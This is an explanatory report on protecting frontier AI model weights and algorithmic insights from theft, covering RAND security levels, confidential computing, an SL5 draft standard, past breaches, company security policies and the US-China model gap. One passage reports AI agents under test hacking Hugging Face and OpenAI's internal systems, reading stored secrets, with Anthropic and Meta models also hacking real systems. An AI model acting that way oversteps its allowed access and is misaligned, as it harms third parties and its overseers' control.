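At SL3, far fewer people can access the weights. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of stealing them or giving in to someone who wants them. The chance that at least one person does so within a year is 63 percent with the 1,000 employees Dean assumed in his forecast, and 3 percent with 30. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but at any similar rate, cutting the number of people this much would greatly reduce the risk.

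The experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless it fell to roughly the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or impractical. RAND proposes that researchers work through a restricted program that runs their experiments without letting them copy the weights, so that many people could study the model but very few would have direct access to the weights.

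At SL4, the company stops trusting software at the most critical points, because a state may know of flaws that nobody else has found. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so a hacker who takes over the computers can't remove the limit. The experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly harmless to ordinary work, while others thought it would severely harm that work without stopping theft.

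SL5 puts security well ahead of keeping the system running. For example, if a critical part of the isolated network fails, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault.

The number of independent layers doubles from each level to the next. If each layer failed one time in ten, independently of the others, two layers would fail together one time in 100, four one time in 10,000, and eight one time in 100 million. Real layers are rarely this independent, because one administrator may manage several of them or they may all rely on the same make of chip.

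### Keeping weights encrypted while a model runs

Model weights are easy to encrypt in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing protects them during the calculation. The weights reach the chip encrypted. The chip uses a secret key built in at the factory to prove its identity and show which software it is running. It gets the key to the weights only after doing so, and it decrypts them in a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. An intruder who controls the server should see only encrypted data.

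RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next big step in protecting weights, but in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use. Anthropic has since described its version, confidential inference, as part of its effort to secure models like Claude. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most for AI security, and confidential computing came fourth.

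Current chips still have gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on a separate processor, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Chipmakers also don't promise to stop physical attacks, which is a serious omission when the attacker is a state. The weights have to exist unencrypted somewhere inside the chip, and a spy who gets into the building could attack it there. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. Researchers have proposed fixes, but some have to be designed into the chip years before it goes on sale.

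A more ambitious idea is to keep the weights in a tamper-resistant module. Companies already use sealed devices that work with a secret key without ever releasing it. RAND recommends developing a similar device for AI that would let data in and results out but never release the weights. Existing devices protect short keys, but this one would have to protect terabytes of data and carry out a huge number of calculations. Gekker and colleagues place the module eighth in their ranking and say it still has to be designed and built.

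### Protecting ideas

These measures don't stop an employee from describing a new training method to a friend. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights, drawing on a workshop with 20 experts. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six of the vectors are new, including former employees talking too freely and strangers reading a screen over someone's shoulder. They also define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five kinds of attacker. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights, depending on which it thinks a rival is more likely to target.

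The experts rated several attack vectors as feasible even for an amateur, and they rated attacks that go through people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker. These attacks don't take much skill because they usually rely on an employee's mistake, such as believing a false story, using a password that has already leaked, or saying too much in a conference talk. An amateur can't steal several terabytes this way, but may well learn an idea that fits in two sentences. The ratings show that such leaks are possible, but not how often they happen or how often an amateur would understand what he heard.

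The main defence is compartmentalization, which means giving each person access only to the information their job requires. It gets stricter at each higher security level.

| Level | How the company divides its insights |
|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams informally share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments have codenames, access lists and their own confidentiality agreements |
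| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart, even from users with special privileges |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, and separate compartments buy through separate channels |

Compartments limit how much a spy can learn. If a company divides its methods among five compartments, a rival needs five spies to get everything, unless one spy is very lucky. But some ideas are valuable on their own, and a spy in the right compartment could still take one. Compartments also prevent researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is one way research advances.

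An internal coding assistant that can read all of a company's code might reveal one team's secrets to another. ISL4 bans coding assistants that run on outside systems. Since the leading companies rely on AI for most of their code, a company at ISL4 would need to run its own assistants and restrict what each one could read.

### What the protection costs

ISL1 and ISL2 impose little burden, and many companies probably already do most of what they require. At ISL3, employees begin to notice the restrictions, because they can no longer use their own devices for research or plug in portable drives. ISL4 affects their private lives. The company restricts foreign travel, reviews what they publish and post, requires them to report certain relationships, and lets them work remotely only from approved places. It also makes them take holidays, partly because a problem may come to light while the person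 hiding it is away. At ISL5, nobody can work on the insights remotely, and staff may live on site.

These rules would be hard to impose on researchers who can easily find another job. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the co-leader of a project to develop SL5, put most frontier companies at around SL2 or SL3. She argued that ordinary government methods would not suit them because security clearances take too long, many technical staff aren't American citizens, and few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. She also thought extreme compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much.

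A company can lose its lead through excessive security as well as through theft, because security can slow research. If it slows research by 20 percent, the company makes 9.6 months of progress in a year and loses 2.4 months to a rival working at full speed. In three years it loses about seven months, roughly the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023. The true slowdown might be much smaller or larger than 20 percent.

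Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts mostly agreed that strict measures were expensive and that a state could get past anything weaker, but disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the trouble. Experts from intelligence agencies mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic emissions essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The intelligence specialists have probably seen more of what states can do, though they are also used to working in buildings with these protections.

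The other major constraint is time, since shielded buildings, chips with new security features and a pool of thoroughly vetted staff can each take years to prepare. A company that waits for proof that a foreign state is after its best model will start too late. Companies can begin work on the buildings and chips early and leave staff restrictions until later, because the restrictions are quicker to introduce.

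### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, is trying to make this kind of early preparation possible. It wants American companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It published its first draft standard, version 0.1, in March 2026. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though this doesn't mean that they endorse everything in it.

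The draft mainly covers measures that take years to arrange, and describes them as additions to the US government's existing catalogue of security controls. The company trains and uses its protected models on a network with no outside connections. Within this network, even more isolated areas called "weight enclaves" hold the weights. Only tested and approved code can run in an enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. The limit should be low enough to make stealing the weights impractical even if nobody notices the attempt.

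Everyone who uses the network must work from a shielded room, normally windowless, with no wireless devices. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times, and anyone without that clearance needs an escort. The company checks parts for tampering and counterfeits, and buys from several suppliers where it can, so that a single compromised supplier does less damage.

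Each enclave has to fit in a single building, which could be a problem for companies that train one model across several data centres. They would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that separate sites might exchange training updates this way once a day, but they call the idea speculative and say that training across several sites may be infeasible.

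An isolated network also needs new data and code from outside, and attackers could hide something harmful in them. The draft requires the company to hold incoming data in a separate area until it passes screening, but says even the best screening available can't reliably catch a sophisticated attack. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help, and whether a company's own approval of its buildings means much.

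NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency, looks for gaps in the security of AI data centres. The agenda for a workshop that July (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the draft SL5 standard and on a RAND standard for SL3. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's original report, proposes a national effort to reach the top level faster.

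Even the target date may be too late. The draft is mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research, and according to the draft, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own page, says that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after AI research is automated.

### Whether a model with many customers can reach SL5

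RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called for more research into protecting models while customers use them. A year later, Thiergart still considered it an open question whether a company could run a model for users at SL5.

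RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It presents a design for an SL5 data centre that runs a finished model, and says companies could build one today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It also relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended.

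The new design is only a partial reversal, because it gives up much of what a commercial service needs. It allows only limited connections, its software is fixed, and few people can enter the building. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also urges others to start on detailed designs and prototypes, so it will be some time before anyone can test the claim on a working data centre.

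A limit on outgoing data protects a popular service less, because the limit must be high enough to serve all its users. Suppose each user receives 50 tokens a second, or about 200 bytes. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would be enough for 500 people at once, and a thief who used all of it would need 231 days to remove a 2-terabyte weight file. A service with a million people online at once would need a limit of at least 200 megabytes a second, which would let a thief remove the same file in under three hours.

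The company would probably notice if a thief sent out stolen weights in place of all its customers' answers. A thief who used just 1 percent of the capacity would be harder to spot and would still finish in 12 days. Spreading the service over a thousand data centres would reduce the flow from each one, but it would also put copies of the weights in a thousand places. A thief who got into several of them could take a different part of the file from each. For a large public service, then, the limit can no longer guarantee that an unnoticed theft will fail, so the company has to detect the thief.

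The draft standard avoids the problem because the public can't reach any part of its network. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI research becomes automated, more of a frontier model's value will come from its use inside the company than from customers. A company could then keep its best model on the isolated network and sell a weaker one. It would give up the income from selling the best model, which might be hard to accept if a competitor was selling one just as good.

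## How well the leading companies are protected now

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at the frontier companies was nowhere near good enough, and many officials have since agreed. Whether they are right depends on who is attacking, what the attacker wants and when the attack comes. A company may be able to keep its model weights from criminals but not from a foreign intelligence agency. It may guard the weights well while its researchers discuss their methods in a chat channel that a lone hacker can read. Its defences may be adequate for its current model but years behind what it would need for one that can automate AI research, which OpenAI expects to have by 2028.

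No frontier company has said that it has reached SL5, so a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states would probably get its model weights. There is little disagreement about this. People disagree more about how well the companies are protected against ordinary state operations, criminals and dishonest employees, and the best evidence on that comes from past breaches.

### Breaches and thefts

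In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the company told its staff and board that April. It didn't tell the public, because nobody had stolen customer or partner data and the hacker appeared to be an individual without government ties. The public found out from The New York Times more than a year later.

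The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI keeps its training data, algorithms and results, according to *OpenAI was hacked, revealing internal secrets and raising national security concerns* in Tom's Hardware. That is reassuring about the weights but much less so about algorithmic insights, which can leak through a chat. Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, argued that a state such as China could have broken in just as easily. If the hacker really was working alone, Aschenbrenner seems right, and the forum's defences were too weak to stop even the second-weakest of RAND's five kinds of attacker.

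In the best-documented theft, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, and prosecutors said they included chip blueprints. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors pointed to documents about copying Google's platform and upgrading it for China's needs.

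In January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, which the law requires for an espionage conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

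Each of those convictions carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

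The judge considered Ding's thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That view helped Ding, but it reflects poorly on Google, because even a disorganized thief was able to copy its files for almost a year. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, 22 months after he began. The 2,000 pages he copied come to about 6 megabytes as plain text, so an alarm for transfers as large as a model's weights would not have caught him.

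Ding's case is good evidence that one dishonest employee could steal technical documents from Google in 2022 and 2023. It provides only weak evidence about Chinese state espionage, and very little about how well Google protects its model weights, which Ding wasn't accused of taking. The chip blueprints may have been of little use without a factory to make the chips.

In February 2026 prosecutors charged three more engineers with stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies and sending confidential data to places including Iran, according to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The Google secrets concerned the processor in its Pixel phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026), so the case is about insider theft more than the race for AGI. Google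 said in response that its safeguards include limits on access to sensitive data and a log of file transfers. It had also begun blocking uploads from company laptops to the messaging app Telegram in 2025, according to Fox Business' *Silicon Valley engineers charged with stealing Google trade secrets*.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from mid-2026, describes several embarrassing lapses at Anthropic that spring. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, before Anthropic meant to announce it. Later that month, the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly got into Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor, on the same day the company launched a limited release of the model.

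Intruders who gain access to a model this way are a much less serious problem than thieves who steal its weights, because the company can cut off their access. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of the harm it could do if misused, and the restriction failed on the first day.

In 2026, attackers tampered with outside software that OpenAI's programmers used. The attackers reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. OpenAI found no evidence of a wider breach.

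### Thefts that nobody has reported

The International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. None of the breaches above is a confirmed case of such theft. Meta's LLaMA weights did leak in 2023, but Meta was already sending them to outside researchers.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A spy who had stolen a model would want to use it quietly, and a company that discovered the theft might keep it secret, as OpenAI did with its 2023 breach. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model at 20 percent. If such a theft had a one-in-four chance of becoming public by now, the lack of news should lower that estimate only to about 16 percent. If the chance of it becoming public were 90 percent,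 the estimate should fall to about 2 percent. A 90 percent chance might be right for a criminal who tried to sell the weights, but one in four seems more realistic for an intelligence agency.

The company might not know about the theft either. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI didn't find out for a week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

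These agents had an advantage over a foreign hacker because OpenAI was already running them on its own computers, but a foreign hacker would probably try harder to stay hidden. In a week, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte weight file at an average of 3.3 megabytes a second, unless the company limited outgoing data to less than that.

### Whether the secrets leaked on schedule

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that America would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. No public case shows Chinese spies stealing such a breakthrough from a frontier company in that period, which ended in June 2026. Ding's case falls outside it because he finished copying files more than a year before the forecast.

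One important advance reached China quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a similar one, R1, in January 2025. This speed is poor evidence of a leak, because o1 showed rivals that the approach worked and DeepSeek had capable researchers who could have worked out the rest.

Distillation gives Aschenbrenner's defenders a better argument. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers for distillation. Aschenbrenner was mainly warning that spies would steal the algorithms from poorly guarded companies, though distillation could also be called a leak.

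The American lead over China on the index that SCSP uses grew between January and November 2025. Chinese models should have gained ground if China had been receiving a steady supply of the best American methods, so this is evidence against a large leak. It is not decisive, because China's shortage of chips could have hidden the benefit, and a spy may have taken something whose value will only become clear later. On the public evidence, Aschenbrenner's forecast has not come true in the form he gave it, but he could still turn out to have been right.

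### What outsiders think

Most outside estimates put the leading companies at around SL2 or SL3. Thiergart gave that range in 2025, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3 in mid-2026. If these estimates are right, a state that makes a serious effort could probably steal the companies' model weights.

These are informed judgments, and nobody has published an audit to support them. Companies keep the details of their defences secret, partly because publishing them would help attackers. A single rating also can't show how security varies within a company. RAND's SL3 calls for suppliers whose security matches the company's own, and the contractor through whom outsiders reached Mythos Preview evidently didn't meet that standard. The model's developer may still have stronger controls on the servers that hold its weights.

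Gladstone AI, an American company that advises the government on AI risks, took a more alarming view. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which it published in April 2025, concluded that the companies were badly exposed to state espionage. Gladstone's founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, interviewed current and former employees of frontier companies, data-centre operators, and former intelligence and special-forces personnel, and took some of the former special-forces members to inspect a data centre. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two weaknesses at the company. Staff had reported one of them on an internal channel, but it went unfixed for months. The Harrises also heard of an attack on a leading company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property.

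Most of Gladstone's sources are anonymous, since employees could lose their jobs for talking, and the published version leaves out technical details that could help a thief. Outsiders therefore can't tell how serious the weaknesses were, or whether the stolen property had anything to do with a frontier model. Employees who are unhappy with security are also more likely to talk about it. Gladstone had a reason to emphasise the worst of what it heard, because it used these findings to support a design for a government-backed project, but its sources may well have been telling the truth. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

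Former officials who testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 were also worried. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said China's main intelligence service would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, argued that the focus on terrorism after 2001 had taken resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said counterintelligence now has to protect many more private companies, but that AI could help detect human spies.

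The officials know more than most people about how foreign intelligence services work, so their agreement makes it very likely that China is interested in these companies. But they mostly described the threat and the American government's failure to keep up with it, and Defense One doesn't report any of them describing a new theft of weights. The White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but it hasn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence programme like the one it ordered for quantum technology.

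David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the same committee that no private company can match the capabilities and intelligence of the states that threaten it. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he argues that the government should give frontier companies classified warnings and help them vet staff and investigate intrusions, and that the companies should meet serious security standards in return. He cites Ding's conviction for economic espionage as a warning and asks what Google and the government changed afterwards. That is still a good question, although the judge has since thrown out the economic espionage part of the verdict.

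### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that ties stronger security to more dangerous capabilities. The 2025 versions of these policies differed widely in how clearly they named the attackers that the security was meant to stop.

| | States | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard | Excludes state programmes that specifically target the company | Excludes people who can request access to systems that process the weights |
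| Google DeepMind | Recommends security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Recommends protection similar to RAND's, which covers insiders from SL3 upwards |
| OpenAI's "High" standard | Doesn't specify which states or operations it should stop | Doesn't specify which insiders it should stop |

Anthropic says it has met its ASL-3 standard, which should stop most attackers from stealing its models' weights. The standard makes an exception for insiders, which matters even if every employee is honest, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account may get the same access. Anthropic also described a later standard, ASL-4, that would protect the weights from state-level attackers, but in 2025 it had not yet worked out the requirements.

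Google DeepMind's policy is the most clearly linked to RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL4 for AI that can do AI research with hardly any human involvement. But a rival state might well make stealing such a model a top priority and mount an OC5 operation. DeepMind also calls these levels recommendations for the whole industry, so they are weaker than a promise.

OpenAI hadn't defined its highest standard, "Critical", in 2025. But its policy, as quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, requires additional safeguards for models that have reached the Critical threshold, or are likely to, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". This rule is useful because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it.

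But the 2025 threshold for AI research was very high. A model reached it by being a better research scientist than humans, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the usual time. The defences would have to be ready well before a model got that far. The rule may also never be applied to some internal models. Researchers often make versions without safeguards, or train a model to misbehave so they can study it, and a company may never test whether these versions have crossed the threshold.

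In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to lower their safeguards if a competitor built similarly dangerous AI without equivalent protection, and Google DeepMind made its adoption of safeguards depend partly on what other companies did. A company that kept strict security while its rivals did not would lose time without doing much to stop foreign states from getting the technology. But if every company reasons this way, one careless company can give the others an excuse to weaken their security.

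Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines, according to KQED's report on the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Pausing development would set a company back more than most security measures would. Still, a company will probably reconsider a security commitment for 2028 under pressure.

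### Why a company might do too little

The companies can fairly claim to have improved. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company lets only approved programs run on its systems, which is one of the measures RAND lists for SL4. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit through the network rather than the special hardware that SL4 requires. It now publishes a roadmap for further security work, which makes it easier to see how much remains to be done. OpenAI publicly disclosed the stolen credentials and the Hugging Face incident in 2026, whereas it had not disclosed the 2023 breach.

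The companies also cooperate more. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs a channel for sharing threat information and has provided more than $10 million for AI security research and evaluations, according to *The AI Security Landscape* by its director (Meserole, 2026). That is a tiny amount for companies of their size (investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in March 2026), but each member also pays for its own security, and the total is not public.

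Even a company that takes theft seriously has a reason to spend less on preventing it than the rest of society would want. Suppose a security measure costs $500 million and cuts the chance of a successful theft from 20 to 10 percent. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost sales, the measure saves the company $200 million on average, which is less than it costs. If the theft would also do $20 billion of damage to other people, the total saving is $2.2 billion, far more than the measure costs. These figures are invented, but a theft by a hostile state could do much more damage to others than to the company.

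Competition makes the gap harder to close. Strict security slows research, and customers can't easily tell whether a company is well protected. A rival that spends the same money on compute gets a better model, which customers can see. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that companies have used their recent investment mainly to buy more compute, and finds no sign that the government will force them to do more about security.

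Companies also have reasons to invest in security. A company that wants government contracts needs to look trustworthy, and one that hopes to stay ahead doesn't want competitors to have its methods. These incentives may be enough for companies to pay for defences against criminals and industrial spies. Companies are less likely to pay for SL5, which costs far more and protects against operations they may never hear about.

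### AI that finds weaknesses

Attackers are also improving. Models can now find previously unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, and hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents at every stage of an attack, according to Meserole. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A company that takes a week to fix its software may now be too late.

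This makes RAND's security levels harder to maintain. If AI agents can do most of the work that once took a hundred people, a criminal gang of ten could run something closer to an OC4 operation on a much smaller budget. A company that kept its defenses at the 2024 standard for SL3 would then become less secure each year. The gang would still lack some of what a state has, such as long-standing access to telephone networks and operatives who can threaten an employee's family.

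The same models help defenders find flaws before anyone exploits them, write fixes and search through more alerts than human staff could read. Frontier companies should benefit more than most, because they can use their best models on their own systems before anyone else has them. Anthropic and OpenAI also give selected outside defenders early or special access to models for defensive work. Meserole argues that the hacking abilities of recent models followed a trend visible for nearly two years, so companies had time to prepare. He speaks for an organisation that those companies fund, but his argument also makes it harder for them to excuse being unprepared.

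Smaller organisations will probably gain less. They often run old software and have few people to install security fixes, and Meserole expects AI to make them worth attacking when they weren't before. Frontier companies depend on many businesses with weaker defences, such as Mercor, a data supplier that was hacked. Even if a frontier company fixes every flaw in its own code, it can still lose valuable data because a contractor was slower to fix theirs.

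## Whether a theft would erase the leader's advantage

If China stole the best American model, it would gain at most the time by which it was behind, minus the time it took to copy the file and get it running. After that, the race would depend on chips and engineers, which spies can't obtain by copying a file.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures the gap by how long Chinese companies take to match what American companies have released. On its combined index of tests, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its list of models runs to December 2025.

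The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre within NIST, got a similar result in spring 2026. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts that model, the best Chinese one it had tested, about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can prepare a model for a published test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

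That gap is large in practice. By CAISI's estimates, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that two Chinese models performed like the leading closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But tests of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, also in July 2026, suggested a wider gap in hacking ability. AISI and NIST's CAISI described these tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,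 study shows*.

Both results can be right, because a follower can be only a few months behind and still much weaker if the leader has just made a jump. The two earlier Chinese models had matched American ones from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen.

Other reports have said that the gap is nearly closed. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's annual AI Index making nearly the same claim, because the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. But a percentage lead on a test is hard to convert into a lead in months, and the best models get similar scores when a test has become too easy for them. Rankings also change quickly. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro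 overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). By early December, the best closed models led it by 11 to 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

In November the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the American lead was six to nine months. Seven months is still a reasonable working figure.

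A state with no AI industry would gain less from a theft than one might expect, because it can already download capable models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been only four months behind the best closed ones. North Korea, for example, can get roughly that close to the frontier without stealing anything.

### Models that nobody has released

All of these estimates compare released models. Kimi K3 came third on a major index in July, but RANE (2026) noted that the rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos, which the public couldn't use. A spy inside a company's network would take the best model there, whether or not the company had released it.

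The true gap is the measured gap plus the time American companies hold back their models, minus the time Chinese companies hold back theirs. If American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, a measured gap of seven months means a true gap of nine. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays, and they vary from model to model. Chinese developers probably wait less, because they are trying to win users from better-known rivals. A theft might therefore gain China somewhat more time than the measured gap.

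### Chips, engineers and the next model

Running one copy of a stolen model takes few chips. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips China can now buy, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 15 of them, which fit in two ordinary AI servers, could hold a 2-terabyte weight file. But a government using the model for research or hacking would want to run a huge number of copies at once, which takes data centres. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. If both countries used the same share of their compute to run the same model for research, the United States could run about seven times as many copies.

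The difference between individual companies can be even larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If the Chinese government stole a model, it could pool the chips of several companies, and it would not have to use chips to train a similar model. A shortage of chips therefore makes theft more tempting, but it also limits what the thief can do afterwards.

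The United States has tried to maintain that shortage. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, though it has since loosened some of the chip rules. Chinese companies legally avoided the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). In early December Congress was considering stricter controls, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

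The new rule would affect a thief only indirectly. An intelligence service would run a stolen model at home, because on rented computers in another country the owner or the Americans might notice it. But Chinese companies that lose their rented chips will have to move ordinary work to chips in China, which leaves fewer for running a stolen model.

China has plenty of engineers who could use a stolen model. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion weights, so its staff have already worked with a model about as large. They would need software that arranges the stolen weights into a working model, and they would have to adapt it if the Americans had designed the model for chips that China can't buy. This would probably take such an experienced team weeks or months.

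Building the model's successor would be harder. The weight file doesn't include the training data, the practice tasks, the programs that grade them or the record of failed experiments. A thief would have to do his own research or steal again to build the next generation. Chinese companies do their own research and could combine it with whatever they learned from the American model.

### How quickly the gap would return

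Suppose a theft cuts the gap from seven months to two, because it takes two months to copy the model and get it running. If China then advances at half the American pace, it falls another half a month behind every month, and the gap is back to seven months after ten. In general, the gap after t months is

2 + (1 − r)t

where r is China's pace as a fraction of America's.

| China's pace after the theft | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Time until the gap is seven months again |
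|---|---|---|---|
| Half the American pace | 5 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| Three-quarters | 3.5 months | 5 months | 20 months |
| Nine-tenths | 2.6 months | 3.2 months | 50 months |
| Equal | 2 months | 2 months | Never |

The gap is measured in months of American progress. If China progressed at half the American speed, a seven-month gap would give the US a lead of 14 months, the time China would need to reach the current American level.

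The result depends almost entirely on r, and half the American pace may be too low an estimate. The gap has gone up and down since 2023 without growing steadily, so Chinese companies have advanced about as fast as American ones on average, despite having far fewer chips. If they kept up that pace after a single successful theft, the theft would help them permanently.

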